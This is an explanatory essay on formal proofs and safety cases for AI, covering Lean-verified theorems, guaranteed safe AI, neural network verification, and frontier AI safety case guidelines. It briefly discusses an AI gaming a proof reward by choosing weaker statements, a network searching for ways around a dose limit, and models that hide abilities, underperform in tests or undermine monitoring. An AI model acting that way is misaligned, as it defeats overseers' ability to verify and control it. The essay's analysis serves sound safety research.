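A statement can also be formally exact and still have little to do with the claim that someone draws from it. The von Neumann–Morgenstern utility theorem, which received a Lean proof in 2025, is a good example. It concerns an agent that chooses between lotteries, which are lists of possible outcomes with a probability for each. The theorem assumes four things about the agent's preferences:

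- Completeness: given any two lotteries, it prefers one or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then it likes A at least as much as C.
- Continuity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, then some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not change which one it prefers.

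The conclusion is that one can give each outcome a number, its utility, so that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. These numbers are unique apart from the choice of zero and unit.

To see how the proof works, suppose a chatbot prefers giving correct advice to refusing, and refusing to recommending a dangerous dose. We assign utility 1 to correct advice and 0 to the dangerous dose. By continuity, some mixture of the two is as good as a refusal. If that mixture is 90% correct advice and 10% dangerous doses, refusing has utility 0.9. Independence lets us replace a refusal in any lottery with this mixture, so every lottery reduces to a probability of correct advice. The chatbot prefers the lottery where that probability is higher.

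A chatbot with the reverse preferences, which likes the dangerous dose best, can also satisfy all four assumptions, with utility 1 for the dangerous dose and 0 for correct advice. The theorem therefore applies equally to both chatbots.

Anyone who cites the proof in an argument about AI alignment therefore has to establish much more, and the Lean proof doesn't help with any of it. A language model might reverse its choice between two answers when a question is reworded, in which case it may have no stable preferences for the theorem to describe. If it does have them, someone still has to find out what they are and show that they match what people want and stay the same in situations nobody has tested.

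### Who reviews the statements?

Suppose an AI system produces a theorem that the medicine chatbot's expected harm is at most 0.001, in the form `∫ q, harm q ∂P ≤ 0.001`. Even if the kernel accepts the proof, a reviewer has to read the definitions behind this one line and ask:

- Is P a probability distribution? Lean's general type of measures includes one that gives everything weight 0, and then every integral is 0.
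- Does `harm` have an expectation?
- Can `harm` be negative? If so, many helpful answers could cancel out a fatal one.
- Does P describe the questions that patients ask? Nobody can answer this from the Lean file alone.

The reviewer can also test the definitions by proving small facts about them, for instance that a chatbot which always recommends a hundred times the correct dose does not meet the bound. The reviewer also needs to look for further hypotheses on which most of the argument depends. Adam Mickiewicz University's *Lecture 6 — Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* (2026) teaches students to tell a full proof from a conditional one, and an example showing that something exists from a result that covers every case.

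People have not always done this work before AI-generated results are published. In May 2026, an OpenAI model solved a problem of Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* reports that OpenAI first sent the proof to independent mathematicians, nine of whom signed a 19-page companion paper. In August, OpenAI published ten more results in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. According to noze, an accompanying file lists their review status as "agent-reviewed", and peer review had not yet begun.

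An AI review can find errors, but it is weaker evidence than an expert's review. In the Fresnel integral case described earlier, every language model asked to judge the faulty formal statement accepted it. As more AI-generated results appeared in the autumn, Vaishnavi Sundararajan of the Indian Institute of Technology, Delhi, cautioned in the Indian Express article *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask* that the proofs could still be flawed.

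In the past, reading the proof was often the slowest part of checking a result. According to the same article, referees spent years on Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture and could not certify all of it, so he sought a computer check. Now a machine can check a far longer proof in half an hour, and AI systems can write such proofs quickly. The time an expert needs to understand a new definition has not fallen nearly as much, so reviewing the formal statements becomes the slowest part.

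Mathematicians can share this effort by reusing definitions. Many people had studied Mathlib's statement of the Riemann Hypothesis before anyone proved it, and everyone who checked Alpöge's proof could rely on their work. A safety claim usually needs new definitions for the model, its users and the harm in question. Software verification also needs a new specification for each application, and as Metz notes in *Cyber Defence*, designers can't anticipate everything that will go wrong.

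The review matters even more when the same AI system writes both the statement and the proof. If its reward depends only on the kernel accepting the result, it can cheat without a kernel fault by choosing a weaker statement, or one that is true only because an undefined integral counts as zero. A person can prevent this by writing and reviewing the statement before the system starts looking for a proof, but they have to know exactly what "safe" should mean.

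## Can theorems about training establish how a deployed model behaves?

A theorem about training can establish how a deployed model behaves only when combined with premises about what inputs the model will receive and what counts as harm. Guaranteed safe AI, the most ambitious attempt to supply those premises, mostly bypasses training and aims to prove properties of the finished system. Existing tools can prove narrow properties of fairly small networks.

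### Equal loss, different behaviour

Suppose a company trains a small network to calculate the dose of a medicine from a patient's weight. Every patient in the training data weighs between 50 and 100 kg, and the correct dose is 10 mg per kilogram. Training could produce either of these models:

- Model A gives a patient of w kilograms 10w milligrams.
- Model B gives 10w milligrams or 500 milligrams, whichever is larger.

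Both models fit every training example exactly, so both have a loss of zero. For a child who weighs 10 kg, model A gives 100 mg and model B gives 500 mg, five times the correct dose. A theorem that training reaches zero loss holds for both models.

A generalisation bound doesn't separate them either, because it covers new examples only from the same source as the training data. It can sometimes be extended to cover use. If the loss lies between 0 and 1 and averages at most ε on that source, and no kind of question is more than c times as common in use as in training, then the average loss in use is at most cε. With ε = 0.001 and c = 5, this is 0.005. But the training data contained no questions from children, so no finite c is large enough once children use the system.

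Even if the source of the questions doesn't change, the bound limits only the average error rate. An error rate of 0.001 allows about a thousand wrong answers in a million, and someone who wants a dangerous answer can look for the questions that produce one.

A network's average accuracy doesn't show how many of its correct answers would stay the same after a small change to the input. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports results for six image classifiers that Kaulen had trained to resist such changes. One of them labelled 83.54% of its test images correctly. For 66.04% of the images, a verification tool proved that the label stays correct when each pixel value changes by up to 2/255 of the brightness range. The tool ran out of time on another 6.58%. That leaves about 10.9% of images that the network labels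 correctly but mislabels after a change that most people wouldn't notice.

Accuracy, like loss, is an average over ordinary inputs, so it doesn't reveal these errors. A wider version of the network was more accurate, at 85.37%, but the tool certified only 60.28% of its answers. The tool ran out of time on 14.33% of the images, so it is unclear which network is more robust.

### Why "harmful" is hard to specify

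Harmful advice is harder to define than a wrong label or a wrong dose. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, consider a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice turns out to be harmful depends on many facts about the person and the world, and people disagree about borderline cases. One could instead forbid only advice that the chatbot believes is harmful, but nobody can reliably read a large model's beliefs. Researchers have proposed formal definitions of harm, but none is easy to apply in general.

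Developers therefore use proxies, which are easier to measure. For the medicine chatbot, a proxy might be that no reply states a dose above the official limit. A reply that tells the patient to keep taking tablets until the pain stops would satisfy this proxy. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a proxy may match people's judgement in normal situations and fail once a system optimises for it. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

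### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues want developers of high-risk systems to provide quantitative guarantees, based on three components:

- The world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world.
- The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
- The verifier produces a guarantee that the system meets the specification in that world model. This can be a proof or an upper limit on the probability of a violation.

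They argue that tests alone are not enough. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without needing its test driver, they write, its failure rate is probably below one per million miles in the same conditions. Even this estimate is generous, because a car that averages one failure per million miles has a 37% chance of passing that test. The estimate also stops applying if conditions change, such as when other drivers become more aggressive around these cars.

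Suppose the medicine chatbot asks for a patient's weight and recommends 10 mg per kilogram, and any dose up to 15 mg per kilogram is safe. The world model could allow the patient's true weight to be up to 10% below the stated one. The dose is then at most 11.1 mg per kilogram of true weight, so the chatbot meets the specification. The proof covers every patient in this range and doesn't require a prediction of what any of them will type. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling people as sets of possible behaviours because an accurate model of a person would probably be too complex to understand.

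Suppose a 70 kg patient enters their weight in pounds, 154. The chatbot recommends 1,540 mg, or 22 mg per kilogram. The proof is still valid, but its world model does not include this mistake.

The paper grades each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked. The table gives some of the levels.

| Component | Low level | Intermediate level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | 1: a trained simulator that nobody can inspect | 3: models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited | 5: no model, because the specification must hold in every possible world |
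| Specification (0–7) | 1: the intuitions of human judges | 4: formal logic that relies on neural networks to recognise some concepts | 7: everything that people might want, in all contexts |
| Verifier (0–10) | 1: improvised tests | 5: automated tests that also use the system's internal states | 10: a sound limit on the probability of failure, with a proof short enough for people to check |

Dalrymple and colleagues consider only verifiers at levels 8 to 10 strong enough. But even a level-10 verifier cannot make up for a weak world model, such as a level-1 simulator.

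The verifier can examine the finished system, or check each output before anyone acts on it, so the guarantee doesn't depend on how the developers trained the system. Theorems about gradient steps might still help developers build a system that passes verification.

### What ARIA's programme has produced

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a government research funder, set up the Safeguarded AI programme, directed by Dalrymple, to develop this approach. ARIA planned to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would use world models and proofs to understand and reduce the risks of other AI agents. The work had three parts: tools for writing models and checking proofs, machine learning, and applications.

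The programme had £59 million, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). Nine teams worked on applications, including one on AI for business processes and another on coordinating electric vehicles, heat pumps and batteries on the power grid. In June 2025 ARIA offered £18 million for one team to lead the machine-learning part, according to DevelopmentAid's *Safeguarded AI Programme* (2025).

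In *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA explains that it has since moved away from its original plan for the machine-learning part, expanded the work on tools and shifted the applications towards cybersecurity. It describes these changes as a response to the rapid progress of frontier AI. Dalrymple has become a technical adviser, and Nora Ammann, another of the paper's authors, now directs the programme. The programme's new goal, set out in *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2*, is an open-source toolkit that large numbers of AI agents can use to produce formally verified artifacts.

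Some of these tools exist, but ARIA still has to develop them into infrastructure that other people can use. According to ARIA, the theory teams intend to produce a dissertation-length definition of the languages for world models and specifications. A toolkit alone would not pass the harder test ARIA set for the programme, which was to show that the gatekeeper works in a safety-critical domain. Cybersecurity is a reasonable place to start because engineers can describe software precisely, but success there would be weaker evidence about systems that deal with patients or power grids.

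### The main objections

In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds, who maintained a widely used software-testing library, supports formal verification as one method among several but objects to exaggerated claims about it. Some of the objections below come from that talk, and others concern difficulties that Dalrymple and colleagues themselves acknowledge.

#### Can anyone build an adequate world model?

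Hatfield-Dodds argues that after proving something about a world model, someone still has to show that the model is close enough to reality. That time would be better spent, in Hatfield-Dodds's view, on threat modelling, which means asking directly what could go wrong and why. The talk's example is a proposal by Tegmark and Omohundro that machines which synthesise DNA should have to prove that their products are safe for humans. Hatfield-Dodds considers such a proof far out of reach because biologists still don't know what much of the genetic material in the human body does.

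Dalrymple and colleagues describe a narrower version, a machine that provably cannot make certain pathogens. If the pathogens are on a fixed list, a program can check each order against the list without a model of the human body. This is much more feasible, but it doesn't stop dangerous sequences that aren't on the list.

They also offer three general replies. First, a world model can include its own uncertainty. Suppose the model has at most probability ε of going wrong at each step, given that it has been right so far. A plan that is safe in the model for n steps is then safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For ε = 0.001, this bound is about 99% for 10 steps but only 37% for 1,000. The calculation is useful if someone can justify a very small ε, which requires the kind of evidence Hatfield-Dodds asks for.

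Their second reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model makes them explicit. This is true, but threat modelling can also make them explicit without the effort of a proof.

The third is that an AI system able to carry out complicated, dangerous plans must predict the world well, so accurate enough models must be possible. But a safety proof has to cover everything the system might do, which is harder than finding the one working plan an attacker needs. People might also be unable to read the system's own model, and the paper acknowledges that accuracy and readability may conflict.

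Some supporters would derive world models from the laws of physics, which are extremely accurate under everyday conditions. But it is difficult to derive a model of a patient or a power station from those laws. Engineers usually use approximations specific to each application and check them by experiment. A formal proof would have to justify each approximation, which, according to the paper, would take an immense amount of computation.

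#### Are the starting facts known?

Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that perfect laws of physics would not be enough. For example, a molecule's toxicity depends on the state of human cells, which nobody can deduce from physics alone. They propose to infer such facts from data and to make cautious assumptions about what remains unknown.

Caution can make a system less useful. If the chatbot doesn't know whether a patient has kidney disease, the proof has to cover both possibilities. When a dose that would help a patient with healthy kidneys could injure one with kidney disease, a refusal may be the only reply that can be proved safe.

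#### Can anyone specify harm?

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that other approaches to AI safety also need a formal account of what the system should do. AI systems could help by proposing specifications and finding cases where two of them disagree. It can also be easier to specify a whole system than its parts. For example, engineers can define a collision for a self-driving car even if they can't define correct object recognition. Some useful properties are simple, such as that nobody can log into a computer without the right credentials.

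These replies are strongest when the harm occurs inside a system engineers can describe. Engineers might prove that a program never reveals its own password. Proving that its ordinary-looking requests never trigger an unknown bug in someone else's server would also require a description of every outside system the program might contact.

#### Is proof too expensive?

Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that proving even simple properties of software required highly specialised labour, and they suggested that AI could do much of it. Evidence from ordinary software now supports that suggestion. AI agents wrote most of the xv6 operating-system proof described earlier. UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol* reports a four-week project that used AI agents to verify parts of the protocol behind the Signal messaging app. The project found no new vulnerabilities,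 but the agents identified known flaws in older versions.

The Signal project covered only part of the app, built on earlier formal work by the Signal Foundation, and needed human review at key stages. Google did not disclose the project's cost. Even so, both projects suggest that proofs about well-specified software are becoming cheaper, but they don't make it easier to model a patient or define harm.

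Hatfield-Dodds welcomes verified software but doesn't think it can replace other AI safety work. Explicitly written programs are unlikely to match machine learning at the tasks it does best. A tool that only recommends actions is also easy to turn into an agent, because a user can put it in a loop that carries out each recommendation. Tegmark and Omohundro's answer is to extract what a network has learned and rewrite it as code that engineers can verify. It is not yet clear how much of a large language model's ability would survive this process.

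### Does undecidability rule out safety proofs?

Another objection is that safety is undecidable. Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually halt. *Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1* (Kang and Kim, 2026) extends this result to safety. For any program M, we can build a new program that first runs M harmlessly and then, if M halts, does something unsafe. The new program is unsafe exactly when M halts. A procedure that could sort all programs into safe and unsafe would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

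This rules out a procedure that works for every program, but it still allows a proof about a particular program. Such a proof usually relies on an invariant, a property of the program's state that holds at the start, still holds after each step, and rules out a violation.

For example, suppose a neural network controls a medicine dispenser, but a short program checks every request. The program records the total amount s that it has dispensed today. It releases a further amount d only if s + d is at most 4,000 mg, and it resets s to zero at midnight. Amounts can't be negative. The invariant is that s is at most 4,000 mg:

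1. It holds at the start, when s is zero.
2. It survives every step. If the program refuses a request, s stays the same. If it releases the medicine, the new total is at most 4,000 mg, and at midnight s returns to zero.
3. It excludes a violation, because s is the amount dispensed that day.

By induction, the dispenser never exceeds the daily limit, no matter what the network requests or how long it runs. The proof doesn't use the network's weights.

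The main reply to the appeal to undecidability is that engineers can design a system so that its safety can be proved, so nobody has to verify arbitrary programs. Kang and Kim recommend doing this before deploying any system that contains an AI agent. Requiring a proof would also exclude some safe programs, because their safety can't be proved in a given theory, but engineers can usually choose a different design.

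Undecidability limits what a failed search for faults can show. Kang and Kim prove that any automatic search that always stops and reports either an exploit or "none found" will miss exploits in infinitely many unsafe programs. This holds no matter how good the AI system proposing the attacks is. By contrast, a valid safety proof covers every attack within its model, including those nobody has tried.

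### From the proved model to the deployed system

According to Kang and Kim, a proof guarantees the deployed system's safety only if four conditions hold. The proof cannot establish any of them. The table applies the four conditions to the dispenser.

| Condition | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| The verifier is sound, so it accepts only valid proofs | A bug in the proof assistant lets it accept an invalid proof for a dispenser that has no limit |
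| The theory in which the proof is written is consistent | The axioms contradict one another, so every program has a "proof" of safety |
| The mathematical definitions capture what people mean by safety | The daily limit allows 4,000 mg just before midnight and another 4,000 mg just after |
| The schema, which links the symbols in the proof to things in the world, fits the deployed system | Someone loads 1,000 mg tablets, but the program counts each as 500 mg |

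Consistency is enough for the second condition because any violation of a safety claim occurs in some finite run. If a program with a safety proof were unsafe, the theory could also prove that such a run occurs, which would make the theory inconsistent.

Many proofs share a verifier and theory, so experts can examine these once for everybody. Kang and Kim think definitions can be shared too, although safety claims usually need new ones. People have to check the schema for each deployed system by comparing the system with its mathematical description. For a theorem about training, the schema also has to connect the ideal update rule to the code that ran.

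### What current tools prove about trained networks

The obstacle to verifying a single pass through a ReLU network is the number of cases to check, not undecidability. Each ReLU neuron is either on or off, and for any fixed pattern of on and off neurons the network is a linear function. There are finitely many patterns, so a program could in principle check them all. But a network with 300 neurons can have up to 2³⁰⁰ patterns, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

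Verification tools avoid most of this work by calculating bounds that cover many patterns at once. They divide the problem into cases only where the bounds are too loose. Take the small network

y = max(0, x) − max(0, x − 1)

for x between 0 and 2, and suppose the goal is to prove that y never exceeds 1.5. Bounding the two terms separately only shows that y is between −1 and 2. Dividing the range at x = 1 solves the problem. On the left the second term is zero, so y = x, which is at most 1. On the right both neurons are on, so y = x − (x − 1) = 1. In the worst case, each extra neuron doubles the number of cases.

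The 2026 competition reported by Ladner and colleagues compared 13 tools on 3,373 problems in its main track. The networks ranged from about a hundred parameters to 138 million.

| Network | Parameters | Property to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Controller for a simulated quadrotor drone | 275 | The controller keeps the drone stable within a given region |
| Filter for sentences sent to a chatbot | About 4,000 | Every point in a box around a sentence's paraphrases receives the correct class |
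| Aircraft collision-avoidance networks (ACAS Xu) | About 13,000 each | The turn advice obeys set rules over ranges of aircraft states |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Changing each pixel value by up to 1/255 doesn't change the label |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | Small changes, to anything from a single pixel to the whole image, don't change the label |

The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems (94%), proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in 1,182. This success rate doesn't carry over to networks in general, because the benchmarks' designers chose problems to suit the competition and its time limits. The winning team also helped design seven of the 24 benchmarks.

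These results are also not machine-checked proofs in the sense used for Lean. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a required counterexample. α,β-CROWN gave one such answer, and an early prototype gave 955. The organisers hope eventually to require a proof that another program can check. As with the certificates discussed earlier, rounding can also make the running network behave differently from the mathematical network the result describes.

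AI has made these tools easier to build. The second-placed tool, vibecheck, solved 3,108 problems, and its developers built it in two months with Claude Code. Model size is still a serious barrier. A language model with 7 billion parameters is about 50 times as large as VGG-16 and 90,000 times as large as the bigger vision transformer. Transformers are so hard to verify that the vision transformer benchmark's designers used models with only two or three layers. Hatfield-Dodds considers even a model with a few billion parameters far beyond what verification tools can usefully handle.

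The quadrotor problem is a small example of guaranteed safe AI. Its world model is a small neural network trained to imitate how the drone flies, and its specification is a form of stability. A successful proof therefore applies to the world model, and someone still has to show that the real drone flies the same way.

The sentence filter comes closest to the medicine chatbot. The filter's designers used data on harmful medical advice and on whether a chatbot admits to being a machine. A separate language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, which the small network classifies. For each sentence, the designers generated misspellings and paraphrases and drew the smallest box that contains all their lists. If a tool proves that the network classifies every point in the box correctly, none of those variants can fool the filter. A new paraphrase might still fall outside the box, and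 the proof doesn't cover the chatbot's replies to questions the filter lets through.

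## How much confidence does a checked lemma add to a safety case?

Checking a lemma by machine removes most of the doubt about its proof but doesn't reduce any other doubt in the safety case. The check adds little confidence when the proof is short and several experts have already read it, though it can add a lot when the proof is long and nobody has.

### Where a lemma sits

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as structured, defensible arguments. Sub-claims support the main claim, as in the earlier medicine-chatbot example. A claim can lose its support because one of its sub-claims is false, or because the sub-claims don't imply it even if they are all true.

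A checked lemma protects only against a faulty inference from the sub-claims to the claim. In the nightly-retraining argument, for example, the lemma gives no evidence that the curvature stays within its limits.

Many steps in a safety case can't be proved. Graydon gives a typical example in *Formal Assurance Arguments*: the engineers searched adequately for hazards, and they manage every hazard they found, so all hazards are under control. An accident caused by an unforeseen hazard would refute the conclusion even if both premises were true. Changing the first premise to "the engineers have found all the hazards" makes the reasoning valid but moves the uncertainty into that premise.

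Bloomfield and Rushby think arguments are worth rewriting in this way. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) introduces their method, which makes the reasoning deductive wherever possible, so that true premises guarantee the conclusion. The remaining doubt is then mostly about the evidence. People writing a safety case also search for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt the case. A failed test is a reason to think a claim is false, while discovering that the test questions were in the training data means the test results no longer support the claim. The finished case includes the defeaters and the answers to them.

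A checked lemma fits easily into such a case, but the method isn't yet common. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies the method to frontier AI and cites a study of 19 practitioners in which at most two named it as a way of gaining confidence.

### Formalising the whole argument

Rushby proposed in 2010 that engineers translate the suitable parts of a safety case into symbolic logic and have a proof checker verify them. Experts could then concentrate on the parts that need judgement. By 2013 he was arguing that calculation should largely replace human evaluation of the argument. A reviewer could remove an assumption and see where the proof fails.

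Graydon reviewed 20 papers that propose formalising assurance arguments and found no substantial evidence of a benefit in any of them. None had shown that safety cases often contain the kind of error a checker catches. According to Graydon, only Rushby openly treated the benefit as a hypothesis that needed testing.

One of Graydon's examples shows an error that a checker misses. A program is given the premises that Desert Bank is a bank, that banks are adjacent to rivers, and that each bank is adjacent to whatever banks in general are adjacent to. It correctly derives that Desert Bank is adjacent to a river, but it uses the same symbol for a financial bank and a river bank.

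Real safety cases contain similar mistakes. Graydon cites a review of three of them by Greenwell and colleagues, who found 45 instances of seven kinds of fallacy. In 16 instances the reasons given were wrong for the claim, in ten the language was ambiguous, and in five the argument left out key evidence. None of the seven kinds is strictly an error of logical form. An engineer could even write such a mistake as a formal rule, such as "code meets its deadlines if it has passed review and unit tests", and a checker would accept any conclusion that follows from it.

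Formalisation also makes a safety case harder to read for managers, mechanical engineers and safety assessors who don't know formal logic. Graydon warns that formalisation could make systems less safe if this difficulty causes more safety errors than the checker finds.

These objections are strongest for arguments in ordinary language, where the logic is usually simple. Proofs of theorems about training have much longer chains of reasoning, and experts make mistakes in them, such as the missing step-size condition in Hardt and colleagues' lemma. For security requirements, Haley and colleagues, whose work Graydon also reviews, sensibly suggested using a formal outer argument to derive the conclusion from stated premises and informal inner arguments to defend each premise. Some of their industrial partners saw no use for the outer argument and wanted to go straight to the premises. That is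 reasonable if the outer argument is very unlikely to contain an error.

### The arithmetic of doubt

Suppose a claim depends on a theorem with n assumptions. If the claim is false, then an assumption is false, the proof is invalid, or the claim fails even though the assumptions are true and the proof is valid. The chance that at least one of these happens is at most the sum of their chances:

P(claim fails) ≤ d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ + p + r

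Here dᵢ is the doubt about assumption i, p is the doubt about the proof, and r is the chance that the claim fails if everything else holds. The doubts need not be independent. If the claim is exactly the theorem's conclusion, r is zero.

For the nightly-retraining argument, the company might group its doubts about the assumptions like this:

- 0.02 that a measurement, such as the size of the gradient, is wrong
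- 0.05 that the code does not perform the update in the theorem
- 0.10 that the curvature or the sensitivity of the scores exceeds its limit somewhere nobody has measured

These add up to 0.17. The claim is only that the approved decisions stay the same, so r is zero.

| Proof | Doubt about the proof | Total before checking | Total after checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, and experts have read it | 0.01 | 0.18 | About 0.17 |
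| Long and AI-written, and nobody has read it | 0.30 | 0.47 | About 0.17 |

The totals after checking are approximate because the checker may have a fault. If the chance of a fault is 0.0001, the total is 0.1701.

Checking makes the long proof about as trustworthy as the short one, but it cannot bring the total doubt below 0.17. With the short proof, the company would do better to measure the curvature and sensitivity more thoroughly, because halving the doubt about those measurements from 0.10 to 0.05 would lower the total five times as much as checking the proof would.

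The bound is conservative because a claim can be true even if its proof is invalid, and because the sum counts a case more than once when more than one assumption is false. If the three assumptions are independent, the chance that at least one is false is 1 − 0.98 × 0.95 × 0.90, or about 0.162. If they tend to fail together, the chance can be as low as 0.10.

Formalising a proof can also add a doubt, because the formal statement may not match its description. Suppose this doubt is 0.03. If the company relies only on the formal version, the total doubt for the short proof rises from 0.18 to 0.20. Keeping the paper proof too avoids this increase, because the lemma would lose its support only if both versions were wrong. For the long proof, the total still falls substantially, from 0.47 to 0.20.

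But formalisation can reveal an assumption that the sum left out, such as the missing condition in Hardt and colleagues' lemma. Adding that assumption may raise the total, but the earlier total was too low.

r is larger if the company makes a broader claim, such as that every urgent question reaches a pharmacist, because the audited decisions may have been wrong or patients may start asking new kinds of questions. If r is 0.08, the total after checking is about 0.25, whichever proof the company used.

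All these numbers are judgements. According to *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, such figures should therefore help compare cases, even if they can't give an absolute probability for the top claim. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) reports Bloomfield and Rushby's argument that no single measurement can capture confidence. A comparison is still enough to judge the value of checking, because checking can never lower the total by more than p.

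### Theory, model and calculation

Doubt about an argument matters most when the argument concludes that a risk is tiny. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that an expert's calculation gives the probability of a catastrophe only on the condition that the argument is sound. The full probability is

P(catastrophe) = P(sound) × P(catastrophe if sound) + P(flawed) × P(catastrophe if flawed).

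Suppose the calculated risk is one in a billion, but the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and the risk is one in ten thousand if it is. The full risk is then about one in ten million, a hundred times the calculated figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

Ord and colleagues, who used the risk estimates for the Large Hadron Collider as their test case, list three places where an argument can be flawed. The table applies their list to the nightly-retraining argument.

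| Place of the flaw | Example | What a proof assistant does about it |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | The company thinks patients are safe as long as the audited decisions don't change, but the danger comes from new kinds of questions | Nothing |
| Model | The theorem describes exact gradient steps, but the code runs AdamW | Makes the description precise enough for people to compare with the code |
| Calculation | The derivation of the radius has a sign error | Finds almost any such error in the proof, but not in calculations outside it, such as the measurement of the gradient |

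If calculation errors account for half the chance of a flaw in the one-in-a-billion example, removing all of them halves the full risk, which would still be about fifty times the calculated figure.

### Pairing a tested system with a possibly perfect one

Even with sizeable doubt about one safeguard, the risk can be small if a second safeguard would also have to fail. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) analyses a system with two components, called channels, either of which can keep it safe. Channel A is complex and probably has faults, so engineers can only estimate how often it fails. Channel B is so simple and so thoroughly analysed that it may be perfect.

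Rushby's *What Is Software Assurance?* defines perfect software as software that will never fail in operation. Failure here means violating a critical claim in the safety case, so software that meets a faulty specification may still be imperfect. The probability of perfection can be a personal judgement or the share of perfect programs among all those that comparable development and testing might have produced.

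Let p_A be the probability that A fails on a randomly chosen demand, meaning an occasion on which the system has to act. Let q_B be the probability that B is not perfect. The system fails only if both channels fail, and B can fail only if it is imperfect. The result, as Littlewood and Povyakalo (2013) summarise it, is

P(system fails on a demand) ≤ p_A × q_B.

For example, suppose the medicine dispenser's neural network requests too much medicine once in 1,000 requests, and there is a 0.01 chance that the short program enforcing the daily limit is imperfect. The chance that a request leads to an excessive dose is then at most 0.001 × 0.01, or one in 100,000.

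This would be hard to establish by testing alone. A system that fails once in 1,000 requests has about a 5% chance of passing 3,000 tests, so 3,000 passes are reasonable evidence for a failure rate below that level. Equally strong evidence for a rate below one in 100,000 takes 300,000 passes. In *Architecture, Arguments, Confidence*, Rushby puts the practical limit for measuring software failure rates at around one in 1,000.

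#### The independence condition

The formula requires A's failure on a random demand to be independent of whether B is perfect. This is plausible if p_A and q_B are known, because whether B is perfect is settled before the demand arrives. Failures of two imperfect channels may not be independent, since the same difficult demand may cause both to fail. If both fail on the same one in 1,000 demands, the pair fails once in 1,000 demands, whereas independence would give once in a million.

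In practice nobody knows p_A and q_B exactly. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017) note that an assessor's beliefs about the two will not be independent. For instance, an assessor might think it equally likely that the developers were careful or careless:

| Developers | p_A | q_B | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0.0002 | 0.002 | 0.0000004 |
| Careless | 0.0018 | 0.018 | 0.0000324 |
| Average | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.0000164 |

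Multiplying the two average failure probabilities gives 0.00001, but the average of the products is 64% higher. An assessor who knows nothing about how the two probabilities are related can claim only 0.001, the average failure probability of A alone.

The demands must also be random. If an attacker looks for requests that make A fail, p_A for those requests can be close to 1, and the bound rises to about 0.01. The same applies if the network itself searches for ways around the limit.

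#### What a proof contributes

A checked proof of the dispenser program can lower q_B, but the remaining doubt must account for all four conditions for applying a proof to a deployed system. Rushby (*Assurance Cases and their Evidence Arguments*, 2016) also notes that formal verification has caveats, and recommends combining confidence that software has no faults with a modest record of failure-free operation.

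Suppose the initial chance that B is imperfect is 0.1, and an imperfect version would fail on 1% of demands. After 300 demands without a failure, Bayes' theorem lowers the chance of imperfection to about 0.005. If an imperfect version would fail on only 0.01% of demands, the chance falls only to 0.097. A short record therefore reveals common faults well, so the proof is most valuable against rare ones.

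A lemma about training doesn't make the trained network a candidate for channel B, because the network would have to never fail at its critical task, and the lemma limits only its loss or how far its parameters move.

### What AI safety cases now contain

Early work on safety cases for frontier AI dealt with models that might deceive their developers. Apollo Research's *Towards Safety Cases For AI Scheming* (2024) announced a report, written with the UK AI Safety Institute and others, on systems that hide their abilities and aims. Anthropic also sketched hypothetical safety cases for a model that might deliberately underperform in tests or undermine monitoring.

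By autumn 2026 developers were starting to use safety cases. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, proposes that developers be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this documentation would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star". It acknowledges that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power is difficult because each new level of AI capability brings unexpected complexity.

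卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, describes the main requirements:

- The case covers alignment training, containment in sandboxes, and live monitoring.
- A member of another team writes a dissent report that looks for holes in the case, and the training team has to respond.
- Senior leaders review the case, and any one of them can veto the run.
- Training pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time.
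- Auditors get enough access to check the case, and a newly discovered problem that could invalidate it triggers a pause.

None of these requirements is a formal proof, and most of the evidence comes from tests, reviews and monitoring. The dissent report resembles the search for defeaters in *Assurance 2.0*. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that the guidelines cover only the reinforcement learning stage, not deployment inside or outside the company. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the guidelines but doubts that following them all would amount to a safety case for sufficiently advanced AI.

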